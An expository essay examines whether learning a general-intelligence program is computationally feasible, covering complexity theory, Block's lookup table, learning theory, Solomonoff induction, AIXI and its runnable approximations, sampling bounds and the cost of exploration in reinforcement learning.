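# Computational tractability of learning as a constraint on artificial general intelligence

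## What it means for learning to be possible but infeasible

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a computer system that can do the range of cognitive tasks people can do. Most organisations trying to build one rely on machine learning. Their engineers set up a large family of candidate programs and a procedure that picks one by its fit to examples, rather than writing the program by hand. Sceptics often doubt that the right program exists, or that the examples contain enough information to identify it. A separate worry is whether learning is computationally tractable. Even if the right program exists and the examples are sufficient to identify it, finding it may take more computation than anyone will ever have.

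In the 1930s, Alan Turing, Alonzo Church and Kurt Gödel worked out which problems a mechanical procedure can solve at all. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounts in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) that from the 1960s on, researchers increasingly thought this was the wrong question, since some machine can solve almost every problem people care about if given enough time. The open question was how much computation a solution takes. Gödel had raised it in a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, which considered the problem of deciding whether a mathematical statement has a proof of at most n symbols. A computer can always solve this problem by checking all 2^n strings of n binary symbols, but with n = 1,000, Aaronson remarks, the universe will have decayed into black holes and radiation long before the computer is done.

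### Computable, tractable and feasible

A problem is *computable* if some program that always finishes can solve it, however much time and memory it needs. It is *tractable* if some program can solve it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size n, such as n^2 or n^3. It is *feasible* if people could actually supply the computation, energy and data needed to solve it.

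A lookup table for conversation shows how a task can be computable but infeasible. The philosopher Ned Block described such a machine in 1981 as an objection to the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell from typed conversation whether the partner is a person or a machine. As *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber, 2007) describes it, the machine stores a sensible reply to everything a partner could type at every point in an hour's conversation, and looks up each reply. Even a small version, with an alphabet of 30 symbols and inputs of 1,000 characters (fewer than two hundred words), would need an entry for each of 30^1000, or about 10^1477, possible inputs. The observable universe holds roughly 10^80 atoms. The task is computable because the table is finite and the program that consults it is trivial, but nobody can build the table. *The Information-theoretic and Algorithmic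 Approach to Human, Animal and Artificial Cognition* (2015) points out that the table grows exponentially while the sentences grow only linearly. In this example, each extra character multiplies the number of entries by 30.

The table is a hopeless method for conversation, but people converse, so better methods exist. A task's tractability depends on the best method that exists, so the failure of one method does not show that the task is intractable. Likewise, a learner obviously could not try every program one by one, but this shows very little about whether learning is tractable.

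A problem can also be tractable but infeasible, or intractable but feasible. The line between polynomial and exponential growth usually separates what is feasible from what is not. Schoolchildren multiply two n-digit numbers in about n^2 steps, while the fastest known method for splitting an n-digit number into its prime factors takes about 2^(n^(1/3)), and most encryption on the internet relies on that gap. But Aaronson acknowledges that a method taking 1.00000001^n steps counts as exponential and would in practice be much faster than a polynomial one taking n^10000. In a less extreme example, a method that needs 2^n steps is feasible at n = 40, where it needs about a trillion, while a method that needs n^3 steps is infeasible at n = 10^12, where it needs 10^36. AGI is one target of a fixed, if unknown, size, so a theorem about how the number of steps grows with n does not by itself determine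 how many steps AGI would take.

### Running a program, finding it and checking it

Consulting the table takes about one step for each character typed, but filling it in is prohibitively hard. *On the Claim that a Table-Lookup Program Could Pass the Turing Test* (2014) rules out the possibility that some set of sentient beings might create the entries by acting out a response to every possible input. The resources needed to run a competent program, to find one, and to check that it is competent therefore need separate accounts.

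The *tractable cognition thesis* holds that humans have only those cognitive capacities that a creature with limited resources can realise in a realistic amount of time. *Parameterized Complexity of Theory of Mind Reasoning in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (van de Pol, van Rooij and Szymanik, 2018) traces the thesis to Frixione and to van Rooij's 2008 article of that name. In its strict form, the thesis equates "realistic" with polynomial time. Van Rooij thought this too strict and proposed a looser form, which allows running time to grow explosively with some feature of the input as long as that feature stays small in practice. *From Empirical Problem-Solving to Theoretical Problem-Finding Perspectives on the Cognitive Sciences* extends the constraint to artificial cognitive systems, whose resources are also limited.

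If the thesis is right, whatever program people run takes little computation, but such a program can still be hard to find. Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020) proved this in *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*. Their formal problem starts from a set of situations, the actions open to an agent, a score for how good each action is in each situation, and a class of permitted mental designs. The task is to find a design whose average score reaches a given threshold, which may be the best possible score or just a good enough one. They showed that finding an adequate design is intractable for each of three classes that psychologists have proposed because designs in them run fast: toolboxes of simple rules of thumb, assemblies of specialised modules, and rules that trade accuracy against effort.

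An agent can also be easy to find but intractable to run. An agent that compares all combinations of actions and situations and then takes the best action is one example, since a short fixed description covers the whole procedure. Making a mind tractable to run can shift the difficulty to designing it, without reducing that difficulty. Rich and colleagues wrote about biological evolution, not machine learning, but they argue that the limit holds for randomised search in general. They also suspect that the actual world is "friendly", meaning that its problems tend to be ones that creatures can solve. Their theorems do not rule this out, because they cover every possible environment.

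Checking a system's competence takes relatively few questions. In Shieber's calculation, a competent candidate answers more than half of all possible questions correctly, and an examiner passes a candidate only if it gets more than three quarters of k randomly drawn questions right. The chance that an incompetent candidate passes is then below e^(−k/16), which is about 1 in 500 for 100 questions and about 1 in 10^27 for 1,000. This bound does not depend on the number of possible questions, so a thousand random draws would be enough to audit even the table with 10^1477 entries. However, somebody has to be able to mark the answers, and random draws will miss failures that are rare but serious. A question that takes a month of work also requires a month of running time each time an examiner asks it.

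### Hard problems and hard cases

Rich and colleagues use the technical term *NP-hard* in their results. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Sudoku is an example, because a completed grid is quick to check even if it was hard to fill in. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP. Mathematicians prove that a problem is NP-hard by translating a known NP-hard problem into it. Rich and colleagues illustrate this with a parent who has an awkward schedule to plan and a child who colours maps so that no two neighbouring areas match. If the parent can easily turn the scheduling problem into a map, and the finished colouring back into a schedule, then an easy way of colouring maps would also be an easy way of scheduling. Since scheduling is NP-hard, map colouring is too.

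Such a proof shows that if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time method solves the problem. P is the class of problems solvable in polynomial time. Nearly all specialists believe that P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it. Because learning algorithms make random choices, arguments about learning often need a slightly stronger assumption, that random choices would not make a polynomial-time solution possible either. This assumption is also unproved and widely believed.

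The proof is also about the *worst case*, the cost on the hardest inputs of a given size. The *average case*, the typical cost on inputs from a stated distribution, can be quite different. The standard illustration is the travelling salesperson problem, which is to decide whether some round trip through a set of cities stays under a given length. Over all possible maps, the problem is NP-hard. Van de Pol and colleagues note that it is almost trivial if the cities lie on a circle, and still fairly easy if only a few lie inside the ring. NP-hardness therefore does not show how hard the problem is on the maps a particular salesperson will meet. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, lists this gap between worst and average cases, along with the immaturity of cognitive science, among the usual reasons why sceptical arguments about AI fall short of proof.

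### What a learning problem is

Computational learning theory, which Leslie Valiant founded in 1984, defines learning formally. The learner receives *examples*, which are inputs drawn from a probability distribution, together with their correct outputs. It then chooses a program, called a hypothesis, from a set of candidates called the *hypothesis class*. The *error* of a hypothesis is the probability that it gives the wrong output for a new input from the same distribution. The learner succeeds if, with high probability, it outputs a hypothesis with low error.

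The difficulty of a learning problem can be measured by its *sample complexity*, which is the number of examples the learner needs, and by the computation needed to learn from them. These can differ enormously. Suppose the hypothesis class contains 2^1000 programs, one of them correct. A program with an error above 1 per cent agrees with m random examples with probability below 0.99^m. At m = 70,000, the chance that any such program fits all the examples is below 1 per cent, even after multiplying by 2^1000 to account for every candidate. A program that fits 70,000 examples will therefore almost certainly have an error of at most 1 per cent. But finding one by trying the candidates in turn could take 2^1000 attempts, about 10^301, because exhaustive search grows with the number of candidates and the examples needed grow only with its logarithm.

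van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, put the building of AGI in this form. Their examples are pairs of a situation and a human behaviour in it, the hypothesis class is whatever family of algorithms the engineer prefers, and success means beating chance by a margin that is not negligible. They claim a proof that the problem is intractable, and Guerzhoy disputes that the proof reaches that conclusion.

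### A budget in bits

Whether a search is feasible depends on how much computation is available. Engineers count training computation in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on real numbers. As of September 2025, the largest published estimate for a single training run was about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which the research institute Epoch AI gave for xAI's language model Grok 4. Later runs may have used more, but the difference matters little here.

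Since 2^89 is about 6 × 10^26, the Grok 4 compute budget is enough to try roughly 2^89 candidates at one operation each. That is every program 89 bits long, about the length of eleven characters of ordinary text. A hundred times more compute would add fewer than seven bits to that length. Any real test would also take more than one operation. If each candidate had to answer 1,000 questions, and each answer took 10^12 FLOP, the same budget would be enough for 5 × 10^11 candidates, or every program about 39 bits long.

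These figures apply to exhaustive search, which is not how anyone trains a model. A modern neural network has billions of adjustable numbers, so training selects from far more than 2^89 possible networks. When training produces a network that is good at anything, it does so without trying the candidates one by one.

### The argument and what would refute it

With these notions in place, the case against AGI by learning takes four premises.

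1. *Existence*: some program with general human-level ability exists.
2. *Search*: learning that program requires a search through, or an average over, an exponentially large space of candidates.
3. *No shortcut*: no method gets an adequate answer from that space at a cost far below the cost of going through it.
4. *Hardware*: no hardware that people could build will supply that cost.

The conclusion is that AGI by learning is infeasible. It applies only to learning, so it would not rule out engineers writing the program by hand or copying it from a brain.

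Human cognition is the best evidence for the existence premise. If cognition is a form of computation and the tractable cognition thesis holds, then every healthy brain runs the kind of program the premise describes, using modest resources. Showing that human thought involves steps no computer can carry out would refute the premise, but AGI would then fail for a different reason.

The search premise mentions averaging because some learners do not choose one program. They average the predictions of all the candidates, weighting each by how well it has fitted the data so far and by its *prior*, the probability the learner gave it beforehand. A prior is one form of *inductive bias*, which is anything that makes a learner favour some hypotheses over others that fit the data equally well. Enough bias would refute the premise, because if engineers could say in advance that the right program lies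 in some small family, only a few bits would remain to be learned. Some bias is necessary. The survey *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) includes the "no free lunch" theorems, according to which all learners do equally well if every possible problem is equally likely. It is much less clear how much bias people can build in without already knowing the answer.

A lock with thirty wheels of ten digits each has 10^30 settings, and a thief who learns nothing from a wrong setting may have to try them all. If each wheel clicks when it reaches the right digit, 300 tries are enough. The number of settings is the same, but the thief now has a shortcut because he can tell when a setting is partly right. Averages allow another kind of shortcut, as when a pollster estimates the opinion of millions from a thousand answers. The argument that learning is infeasible depends mostly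 on the premise that no shortcut exists. One method that works on the problem at hand would refute this premise, but establishing it takes a proof that covers every method, including those nobody has invented. The usual candidate is a proof that the problem is NP-hard, which rules out shortcuts only for the hardest cases and only if P ≠ NP.

The hardware premise depends on how many operations learning requires, so calling that number "exponential" without giving the exponent doesn't settle it. If learning takes 2^100 operations, about 2,500 times the compute used for Grok 4 would be enough, and it would be rash to call that impossible. If it takes 2^1000, Grok 4's compute falls short by a factor of about 10^274, and no plausible growth in computing power will close that gap.

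### Other grounds for doubt

Guerzhoy groups the arguments for doubting that language models can reach human-level language by the proposed limit. Human-level language might be uncomputable, computable but intractable, or tractable but unlearnable from a feasible amount of data. It might be beyond what these models can represent. Or it might not be a computational process, in which case expecting it from a program is a category error.

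Roger Penrose's appeal to Gödel's incompleteness theorems, made against artificial intelligence in general, is an argument from uncomputability. Jerry Fodor's worry that human-level thought requires solving the "frame problem", which is intractable in general, is a hedged argument from intractability. The description of language models as "stochastic parrots", which Guerzhoy reads as a comparison with simple tables of word frequencies, is a claim about what they can represent. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's thesis that text alone cannot teach meaning is an accusation of category error. Guerzhoy was surprised by how many of the arguments are about learnability once stated precisely, including Yann LeCun's complaint that language models lack a model of the world. Mathematical results suggest that a large enough network can represent such a model, so the remaining doubt is whether text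 is enough to learn it from.

The four-premise argument belongs with the claims of unlearnability, but it fits that category imperfectly because Guerzhoy defines the category by the amount of data, and the premises concern computation. The two can differ enormously, as with the class of 2^1000 programs, which requires 70,000 examples but 10^301 attempts. Guerzhoy treats van Rooij and colleagues' argument as the model case of unlearnability, although their imaginary engineer has perfect data and fails because of computation. Brcic and Yampolskiy sort impossibility results by mechanism, and their table lists unlearnability under both deduction, because for some problems no procedure can decide whether they are learnable, and intractability.

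Guerzhoy also replies to arguments from intractability in general. Physical processes on Earth produced organisms with human-level language. If producing such organisms is intractable on the assumption that P ≠ NP, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened here, and he finds it easier to doubt the assumption than to believe in the accident. Other explanations are possible, because intractability describes how the required resources grow over all cases, and evolution had to deal with only one. That case may have been easy, or it may have been demanding but still within the reach of some four billion years of selection across a whole planet. If it was demanding, the existence of people is compatible with P ≠ NP and required no great stroke of luck, but repeating the process could still take more resources than any engineer has.

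## Ideal learners that average over every program

The search premise is true by definition for one family of learners, those that treat every possible program as a candidate. Their designers assume nothing about the task except that shorter programs are preferable. With unlimited computation, these learners would need about as little data as any learner could. They are the clearest example of a learner that mathematicians can specify completely but nobody can run.

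### Solomonoff induction

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed a way to predict how any sequence of symbols continues. His method uses a programming language in which programs are strings of bits and no program is the beginning of another. It considers every program whose output starts with the data seen so far, and gives each one the weight 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is its length in bits. This weight is the chance of producing that program by flipping a coin for each bit. The predicted probability that the next symbol is a 1 is the total weight of the programs that fit the data and print a 1 next, divided by the total weight of all the programs that fit the data.

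Suppose only three programs fit the data so far, with lengths of 10, 12 and 15 bits. The 10-bit program prints a 1 next and the others print a 0. Their weights are in the ratio 32 : 8 : 1, so the method predicts a 1 with probability 32/41, or 78 per cent. The method learns only by eliminating programs that predict wrongly, so if the next bit is a 0, the 10-bit program drops out and the 12-bit program holds 8/9 of the remaining weight.

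In the real method, infinitely many programs fit the data, but their average prediction converges quickly. Hutter (2003) sets out Solomonoff's main theorem in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*. The theorem applies to data from a computable source, possibly a random one, whose shortest program is K bits long. The expected squared gap between the predicted and true probability at each symbol, summed over an endless sequence, is at most about 0.35K plus a constant. For a source of 1,000 bits, the bound is roughly 350 plus the constant, even though there are 2^1000 strings of that length.

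No computer can calculate this average exactly. A program that has printed nothing new for a billion steps may print the next symbol later or may loop forever, and Turing proved that no procedure can settle this for every program. A computer can still approximate the average by running all programs for longer and longer and adding the weight of each one as it matches the data. The running total rises towards the true value, but nobody can tell how far below it the total still is. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) uses the term "semi-computable" for this situation.

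### AIXI

Solomonoff's method only predicts. Marcus Hutter extended it in 2000 to an agent that acts, which he named AIXI. At each step the agent takes an action a and receives an observation o and a numerical reward r. At step t, looking m steps ahead, it takes the action aₜ that achieves the maximum in this expression, which follows the notation of Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*:

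max(aₜ) Σ(oₜrₜ) … max(aₜ₊ₘ) Σ(oₜ₊ₘrₜ₊ₘ) [rₜ + … + rₜ₊ₘ] Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

The expression is easiest to read from the right. Each q is a program that could be the agent's whole environment, which takes in actions and outputs observations and rewards. The last sum covers only programs that, given all the actions from the first step to step t+m, output exactly the past observations and rewards and the imagined future ones on a given branch. The combined weight of these programs measures how plausible the branch is. The square brackets contain the total reward along it. The remaining sums over what the environment might do alternate with maximums over what the agent might do, because the best action at a later step depends on what the agent has seen by then.

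The two expectations, one over programs and one over futures, are hard to compute for different reasons. The sum over programs is uncomputable, for the same reason as Solomonoff's. The sum over futures is finite, and a computer could calculate it if given the probabilities, but it grows exponentially with the number of steps. With 10 possible actions and 10 possible observations (each with its reward), every step multiplies the number of futures by 100, so twenty steps give 100^20, or 10^40. At one operation per future, a single decision would take twenty trillion times the compute used to train Grok 4. The compute used to train Grok 4 would be enough to look 13 steps ahead.

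Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) explain in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report co-written by Hutter, that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no agent earns a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more. In a particular environment, another agent may do better. The choice of programming language also matters more than it does for prediction, since it determines which programs are short. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recounts the example of a "dogmatic prior", under which the agent starts out nearly certain that any departure from some arbitrary policy will bring zero reward forever. Even with unlimited computation, such an agent never departs from the policy and so never finds out that it was wrong.

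Hutter says explicitly that the theory concerns how much experience an agent needs, not computing time. His example is a message encrypted with RSA, a widely used cipher. Anyone who can split the public key into its two prime factors can read the message, and a short program can do this, very slowly. AIXI therefore has only a few bits to learn, so the theory classes decryption as an easy task, even though it is infeasible on any real computer for keys of the usual size.

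### AIXItl

Hutter made a computable version, AIXItl, by restricting the candidates to programs of at most l bits that run for at most t steps per action. These candidates are complete agents rather than models of the environment, and each one proposes an action and claims how much reward will follow. Before acting, AIXItl checks every possible proof up to some maximum length and keeps only the candidates proven never to overstate their expected reward. Each time it acts, it runs all the remaining candidates and performs the proposed action with the highest claimed reward.

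Hutter proved that, on a ranking he derives from AIXI, AIXItl is at least as intelligent as any agent within the same limits whose claims have a short enough proof. If a program with general human-level ability exists and its claims are provable, then people can already write down a procedure at least as good on this ranking. In that sense, the problem of AI is solved except for what Hutter calls "(mere) computational questions".

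Each action takes on the order of t·2^l steps. For l = 1,000 bits, about two lines of text, the factor 2^l is about 10^301. Even at l = 89, with one operation per program, a single action would use up the Grok 4 compute budget. The initial search through proofs takes even more steps, on the order of P^2·2^P if the longest proof has P bits, because a proof about a program is typically much longer than the program. Hutter describes the factor 2^l as unreasonably large and expects that removing it without giving up generality will be very difficult. The RSA example suggests why. A key's prime factors fit into a short, fast program, so an agent that quickly matched every such program would have to recover the factors, which would break the cipher.

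### Optimal up to a constant

AIXItl belongs to a family of methods that are provably almost as fast as the best possible method but useless in practice. The simplest, which Leonid Levin published in 1973, applies to problems where a computer can check a proposed solution, such as factoring a number. Levin search runs all programs side by side, gives each ℓ-bit program a share 2^(−ℓ) of the computer's time, and checks each program's output. After T steps in total, an ℓ-bit program has run for T/2^ℓ steps. If the best program has ℓ bits and needs t steps, including the check, Levin search therefore finishes within about 2^ℓ·t steps. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (Chedid, 2017) gives the same bound.

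The factor 2^ℓ does not depend on the size of the input, so complexity theorists count it as a constant. By that standard, Levin search is as fast as any other method, including methods nobody has discovered. If P = NP, it already finds solutions to Sudoku and scheduling problems in polynomial time. But if the best program is 1,000 bits long and finishes in a microsecond, the bound for Levin search is about 10^301 microseconds, while the universe is roughly 4 × 10^23 microseconds old.

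Hutter found a way to reduce the multiplying factor to 5. His method, in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, starts from any program that solves the problem, however slowly. It searches for proofs that other programs compute the same function within some time limit, and it runs the program with the best limit. The restriction to provable limits is necessary because, for some problems, every program can be replaced by a faster one.

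The exponential factor now appears in other terms. Chedid writes out the full bound, which includes a fixed term of at least 40·2^(f+1) steps, where f is the length in bits of the proof that the fast program is correct and fast. For a 1,000-bit proof, this term exceeds 10^302 steps. Another term multiplies the time needed to evaluate the time limit by a similar exponential. The fixed term becomes negligible only on inputs where the fast program itself runs for more than 10^302 steps, which is longer than anyone will ever run a program.

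### Versions that run

Veness and colleagues built the first version of AIXI that runs on an ordinary computer. They named it MC-AIXI-CTW after its two parts, Monte Carlo tree search and context tree weighting, which replace the two sums in Hutter's formula.

Tree search replaces the sum over all futures with a sample. The agent simulates a few hundred or a few thousand futures, choosing more often the actions that have turned out well so far, and averages the rewards. In one test, the agent had four moves on a grid of 16 cells, saw only its reward, and looked 12 steps ahead, which gives 8^12, or about 70 billion, futures. It came close to optimal play with 500 simulations per move, which took 0.3 seconds.

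Context tree weighting replaces the sum over programs with a sum over much simpler predictors. Each predictor is a tree that assigns a probability to the next bit based on a variable number of the most recent bits in the agent's history, up to a fixed depth. The agent averages over all these trees, giving smaller ones more weight. There are 677 trees of depth at most 4 and 458,330 of depth at most 5. At depth 32, the smallest setting in the experiments, the number of trees has about 760 million digits.

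Even so, the computer finds the exact average in a number of steps proportional to the depth, because each new bit changes only the nodes along one path. At each node it averages two predictions, one from stopping there and one from looking a bit further back, and the result at the root equals the average over every tree. Averaging over a very large space can therefore take little computation if the candidates share parts, so that one calculation serves many of them, but arbitrary programs have no such common structure.

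The price is generality. No tree in the experiments looked back further than about 96 bits, which in the largest game is fewer than four moves, and a tree of this kind cannot represent an open-ended rule such as "the next number is prime". Within those limits the agent learned near-optimal play in eight small games:

| Game | Steps of experience | Search time per move |
|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional maze | 5,000 | 0.1 s |
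| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 0.5 s |
| Tiger (guess which door hides the tiger) | 25,000 | 10.6 s |
| Extended Tiger (the agent must also stand up first) | 50,000 | 12.6 s |
| 4 × 4 grid | 25,000 | 0.3 s |
| Noughts and crosses against a random player | 500,000 | 4.1 s |
| Rock-paper-scissors against a biased player | 10,000 | 2.5 s |
| Kuhn poker (three cards) | 5,000,000 | 0.1 s |

The same agent learned all of these games without having any of their rules built in, which is evidence of generality on a small scale. The results are weaker evidence about planning. Veness and colleagues replaced the tree search with a cruder method that compares only the options for the next action and plays at random after that, and the scores barely changed in most games. They attributed this to their modest choice of tests. The cruder method failed badly only in Extended Tiger, where its average reward was −0.97,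 against 3.97 for the tree search. The researchers also tried a version of Pacman with about 10^60 possible states, for which nobody knows the optimal policy.

Later work has addressed each sum separately. *A Monte Carlo Algorithm for Universally Optimal Bayesian Sequence Prediction and Planning* (2010) samples from the full range of programs instead of listing them all. *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions* (2022) still uses context trees but lets them branch on logical statements about the agent's situation, so that engineers can add background knowledge. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) describes Self-AIXI, a variant that learns to predict its own actions and uses the predictions to estimate the actions' value without an exhaustive search.

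Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, remove the sum over futures. Their agent, AIQI, has no model of the environment and directly predicts how much reward will follow each available action, so choosing among 10 actions takes 10 predictions instead of a sum over 10^40 futures. They prove that AIQI gets arbitrarily close to optimal behaviour in the long run, provided that its candidate predictors include the true one. The theorem does not bound how long this takes, and the agent still averages over a class of predictors that has to be vast if the agent is to be general. Seventeen years after the first approximation, this line of work still tests its agents on toy problems. Kim and Lee again used context trees and compared AIQI with the older agent on three of the same games: rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and the 4 × 4 grid. They ran AIQI for 100,000 steps per game and the older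 agent, which has to search before every move, for 10,000.

Neural networks have also been used to approximate ideal learners. *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025) trains a network to approximate the shortest possible description of an abstract puzzle's data, which is what an ideal predictor would find. In 2024 Grau-Moya and colleagues proposed training networks on the output of randomly generated programs, with limits on the programs' length and running time that are relaxed as the networks grow.

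### From the ideal to general intelligence

The forum post *Computation complexity of AGI design* comes close to concluding that general intelligence is infeasible because the ideal general learner is. It points out that putting a time limit T on Solomonoff's programs makes the method computable but slows it down by a factor of about T·2^T. It adds that an AGI would be a "magic wand", since people could delegate every other problem to it, and that complexity theory tends to rule out such things. The post conjectures that the computation needed to find an AGI program grows exponentially with the program's length. It explains human intelligence as extreme luck, which observers notice only because they would not exist otherwise.

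One reply is that AIXItl is brute-force search, which is the best method only when nothing is known about the problem and wrong answers give no clue to the right one. Real-world problems have structure, and an agent that uses it will easily beat AIXItl. The reply overstates its case by describing AIXItl as treating all solutions as equally likely, when the theory behind it favours simple environments. But its main point holds, because AIXItl never uses a partial success to narrow its search and so takes as many trials as opening the thirty-wheel lock without listening for clicks.

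The factor 2^l also applies to only one method, just as the size of the lookup table applied to only one way of producing conversation. According to the forum post, a machine that could solve NP-hard problems quickly could also estimate the time-limited average quickly, given some assumptions about the accuracy required. A proof that this factor is unavoidable would therefore have to assume at least that P ≠ NP.

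AIXI is a much higher standard than AGI. It achieves the best possible average performance over all computable environments, including some where success requires breaking a cipher. People cannot do that, so an AGI need not either. The post's author accepts that humans have no special power to solve NP-hard problems, and agrees with another commenter that human-level ability could be feasible even if the general problem is exponential. AIXItl's infeasibility shows that nobody will build a perfect, fully general learner by enumeration. Ruling out AGI would take a separate argument that adequate performance on human tasks is also infeasible.

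Researchers disagree about how relevant the ideal is to practical systems. Hutter calls AIXI a "gold standard" for research on AGI, and Veness and colleagues call it an "optimality notion", a definition of the best behaviour when computation is unlimited. Genewein and colleagues go further and suggest that training a large language model can count as approximating Solomonoff's method with limited resources. Training pushes the model to give high probability to the text that comes next. If the text comes from many different sources, the best possible predictor is a weighted average over those sources, and with a broad enough range of sources this average approaches Solomonoff's predictor. They compare the theory to thermodynamics, which applies to combustion engines but does not explain how to build one.

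*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) rejects that reading. The title contrasts compressing data through their statistical regularities, as in Claude Shannon's information theory, with finding the program that produced them. For example, the digits of π look statistically random, so a purely statistical compressor gains nothing on them, but a short program can print them all. Good compression of ordinary text does not show which of the two a model is doing. Genewein and colleagues themselves concede that Universal AI theory is not the main driver of modern AI, and that their arguments for the connection are neither complete nor conclusive.

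Whether or not language models approximate Solomonoff's average, the amount of computation AIXItl requires does not show that AGI by learning is infeasible. If they do approximate it, then a useful approximation takes vastly less computation than the brute-force methods, because engineers have trained such models. If they do not, then the computation required for the ideal is irrelevant to them.

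How good an approximation that takes little computation can be is still an open question. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, analyse a predictor whose training loss exceeds the ideal predictor's by a small number of bits, η. In an environment whose shortest program has K bits, the extra prediction error can be of the order of η·2^K. With η = 0.01 and K = 40, that is about ten billion, while the ideal predictor's total error would be of the order of 40. The extra error can be this large because such an environment has a weight of only about 2^(−40) in training, so a predictor can fail there completely with almost no effect on its loss. However, the average extra error across environments, weighted as in training, is only of the order of η.

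The tasks people care about are not a random draw from all programs, so neither figure applies to them directly. Li and Teng also cover the intermediate case, where no environment is more than C times as common in use as it was in training. The error is of the order of log C + C·η. An approximate learner can therefore do well on human tasks if they are common enough in its training data, and the guarantee weakens steadily for tasks that were rare in training.

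## When an average over a vast space can be estimated cheaply

Averaging over an exponentially large space of candidates can take little computation. Context tree weighting does this efficiently because its trees share parts. Random sampling does not need shared parts, so it applies more widely.

In 1963 the statistician Wassily Hoeffding proved a bound on how far the average of a random sample is likely to stray from the true mean. Take a quantity that always lies between 0 and 1, such as a program's mark on a question. To estimate its mean to within ε, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, it is enough to average n independent draws, where

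n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For an error of at most 0.01 with 95 per cent confidence, the formula gives about 18,400 draws. As in Shieber's calculation, the size of the space does not appear in the formula, so a larger space requires no more draws. However, each further decimal place of accuracy multiplies the number of draws by 100.

An agent with a simulator and a fixed plan can therefore estimate the plan's average reward from 18,400 simulated futures, even where AIXI would go through 10^40. Sampling may not find the best plan, however. The agent can evaluate any one of 10^20 plans this way, but if only one works, a random sample of plans will almost certainly miss it.

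### When the value lies in rare cases

In a lottery with 10^20 tickets, one of which pays £10^20, the average ticket is worth £1. Someone who samples 18,400 tickets has about two chances in 10^16 of drawing the winner, so they will almost certainly estimate the average as zero. Hoeffding's bound still holds. If the prize is rescaled to 1, the true mean is 10^−20, and an estimate of zero is well within 0.01 of it. But the estimate is useless for valuing a ticket, because the permitted error is far larger than the mean itself. Estimating a small probability p to within a tenth of its value takes roughly 100/p draws, or 10^22 here.

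Statisticians can get round this if they know roughly where the rare cases are. They draw those cases more often than they really occur and give each one proportionally less weight, which is called importance sampling. If half of the draws were of the winning ticket, each win would count as £2 instead of £10^20, and about 74,000 draws would give the average to within a penny. But anyone who could arrange this would already know which ticket wins. Someone who knew only that the winner was in a certain batch would need a number of draws proportional to the size of the batch. A learner's prior similarly directs attempts to where success is more likely.

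### The combination lock

A lock with 20 steps and 10 choices at each step shows how much a prior can help. It opens only if all 20 choices are right, so blind trial takes about 10^20 attempts. If the lock clicks after each correct choice, as the thirty-wheel lock does, it takes at most 200 tries.

Without the click, a learner can still do well if its prior favours the right choices. If it makes the right choice with probability q at each step, independently of the other steps, a whole attempt succeeds with probability q^20, and the expected number of attempts is 1/q^20. For q = 0.9 that is about 8, and for q = 0.5 about a million. Longer locks need a better prior:

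| Probability of the right choice at each step | 20 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (blind trial) | 10^20 | 10^100 | 10^1000 |
| 0.5 | 1 million | 10^30 | 10^301 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 38,000 | 6 × 10^45 |
| 0.99 | 1.2 | 2.7 | 23,000 |

In every row, the number of attempts grows exponentially with the number of steps. A prior slows this growth, but it remains exponential. To open a lock of 1,000 steps within a million attempts, a learner has to be right 98.6 per cent of the time at each step. If the lock clicks after each correct step, even blind trial needs at most 10,000 tries.

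Real tasks are usually easier than the lock. A theorem can have many proofs, and a programmer can go back and correct a mistake. If a fraction f of all sequences succeed, blind trial takes about 1/f attempts, however many sequences there are. The search premise therefore implies an infeasible amount of computation only if successful programs are extremely rare among those the learner is likely to try, and the learner gets almost no guidance from its failures.

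### Exploration when the reward comes at the end

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with this situation. The learner acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to get more. If it has never seen a reward, it must *explore* by trying actions whose results it does not know.

The amount of exploration the silent lock requires has a lower bound that applies to every learner. Suppose all combinations are equally likely, only one works, and a failed attempt reveals only that it failed. After N different attempts, the probability that the learner has opened the lock is N/10^20, regardless of how it chose them. A 50% chance of success therefore takes 5 × 10^19 attempts. This bound does not depend on P ≠ NP or any other unproved assumption, because the learner lacks information that faster computation would not supply. In general, with A choices at each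 of H steps, the number of attempts grows as A^H.

The bound fails if the learner can see whether all its choices so far are correct. Suppose a light stays green until the first wrong choice. The learner can then repeat the steps it knows, test one new choice, and open the lock in at most 200 attempts, even though the only reward comes at the end. A long delay before the reward therefore makes exploration exponential when the relevant state of the world is hidden, as in the silent lock, or when the learner explores badly, but not by itself. A learner that chooses at random until its first reward still needs about 10^20 attempts, because it never uses the light.

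For decision problems with visible states, some methods need a number of attempts that grows only polynomially with the number of states, actions and steps. But practical tasks have an astronomical number of distinguishable states, so a learner has to treat new states as similar to old ones, and the guarantee depends on how well it does that. Hidden states also make planning hard, even for an agent that already knows all the rules. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that when states are hidden, finding the best plan over a limited number of steps is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, a class that includes all of NP. This is a worst-case result about the best plan, so it leaves open how hard it is to find a good plan for an ordinary task.

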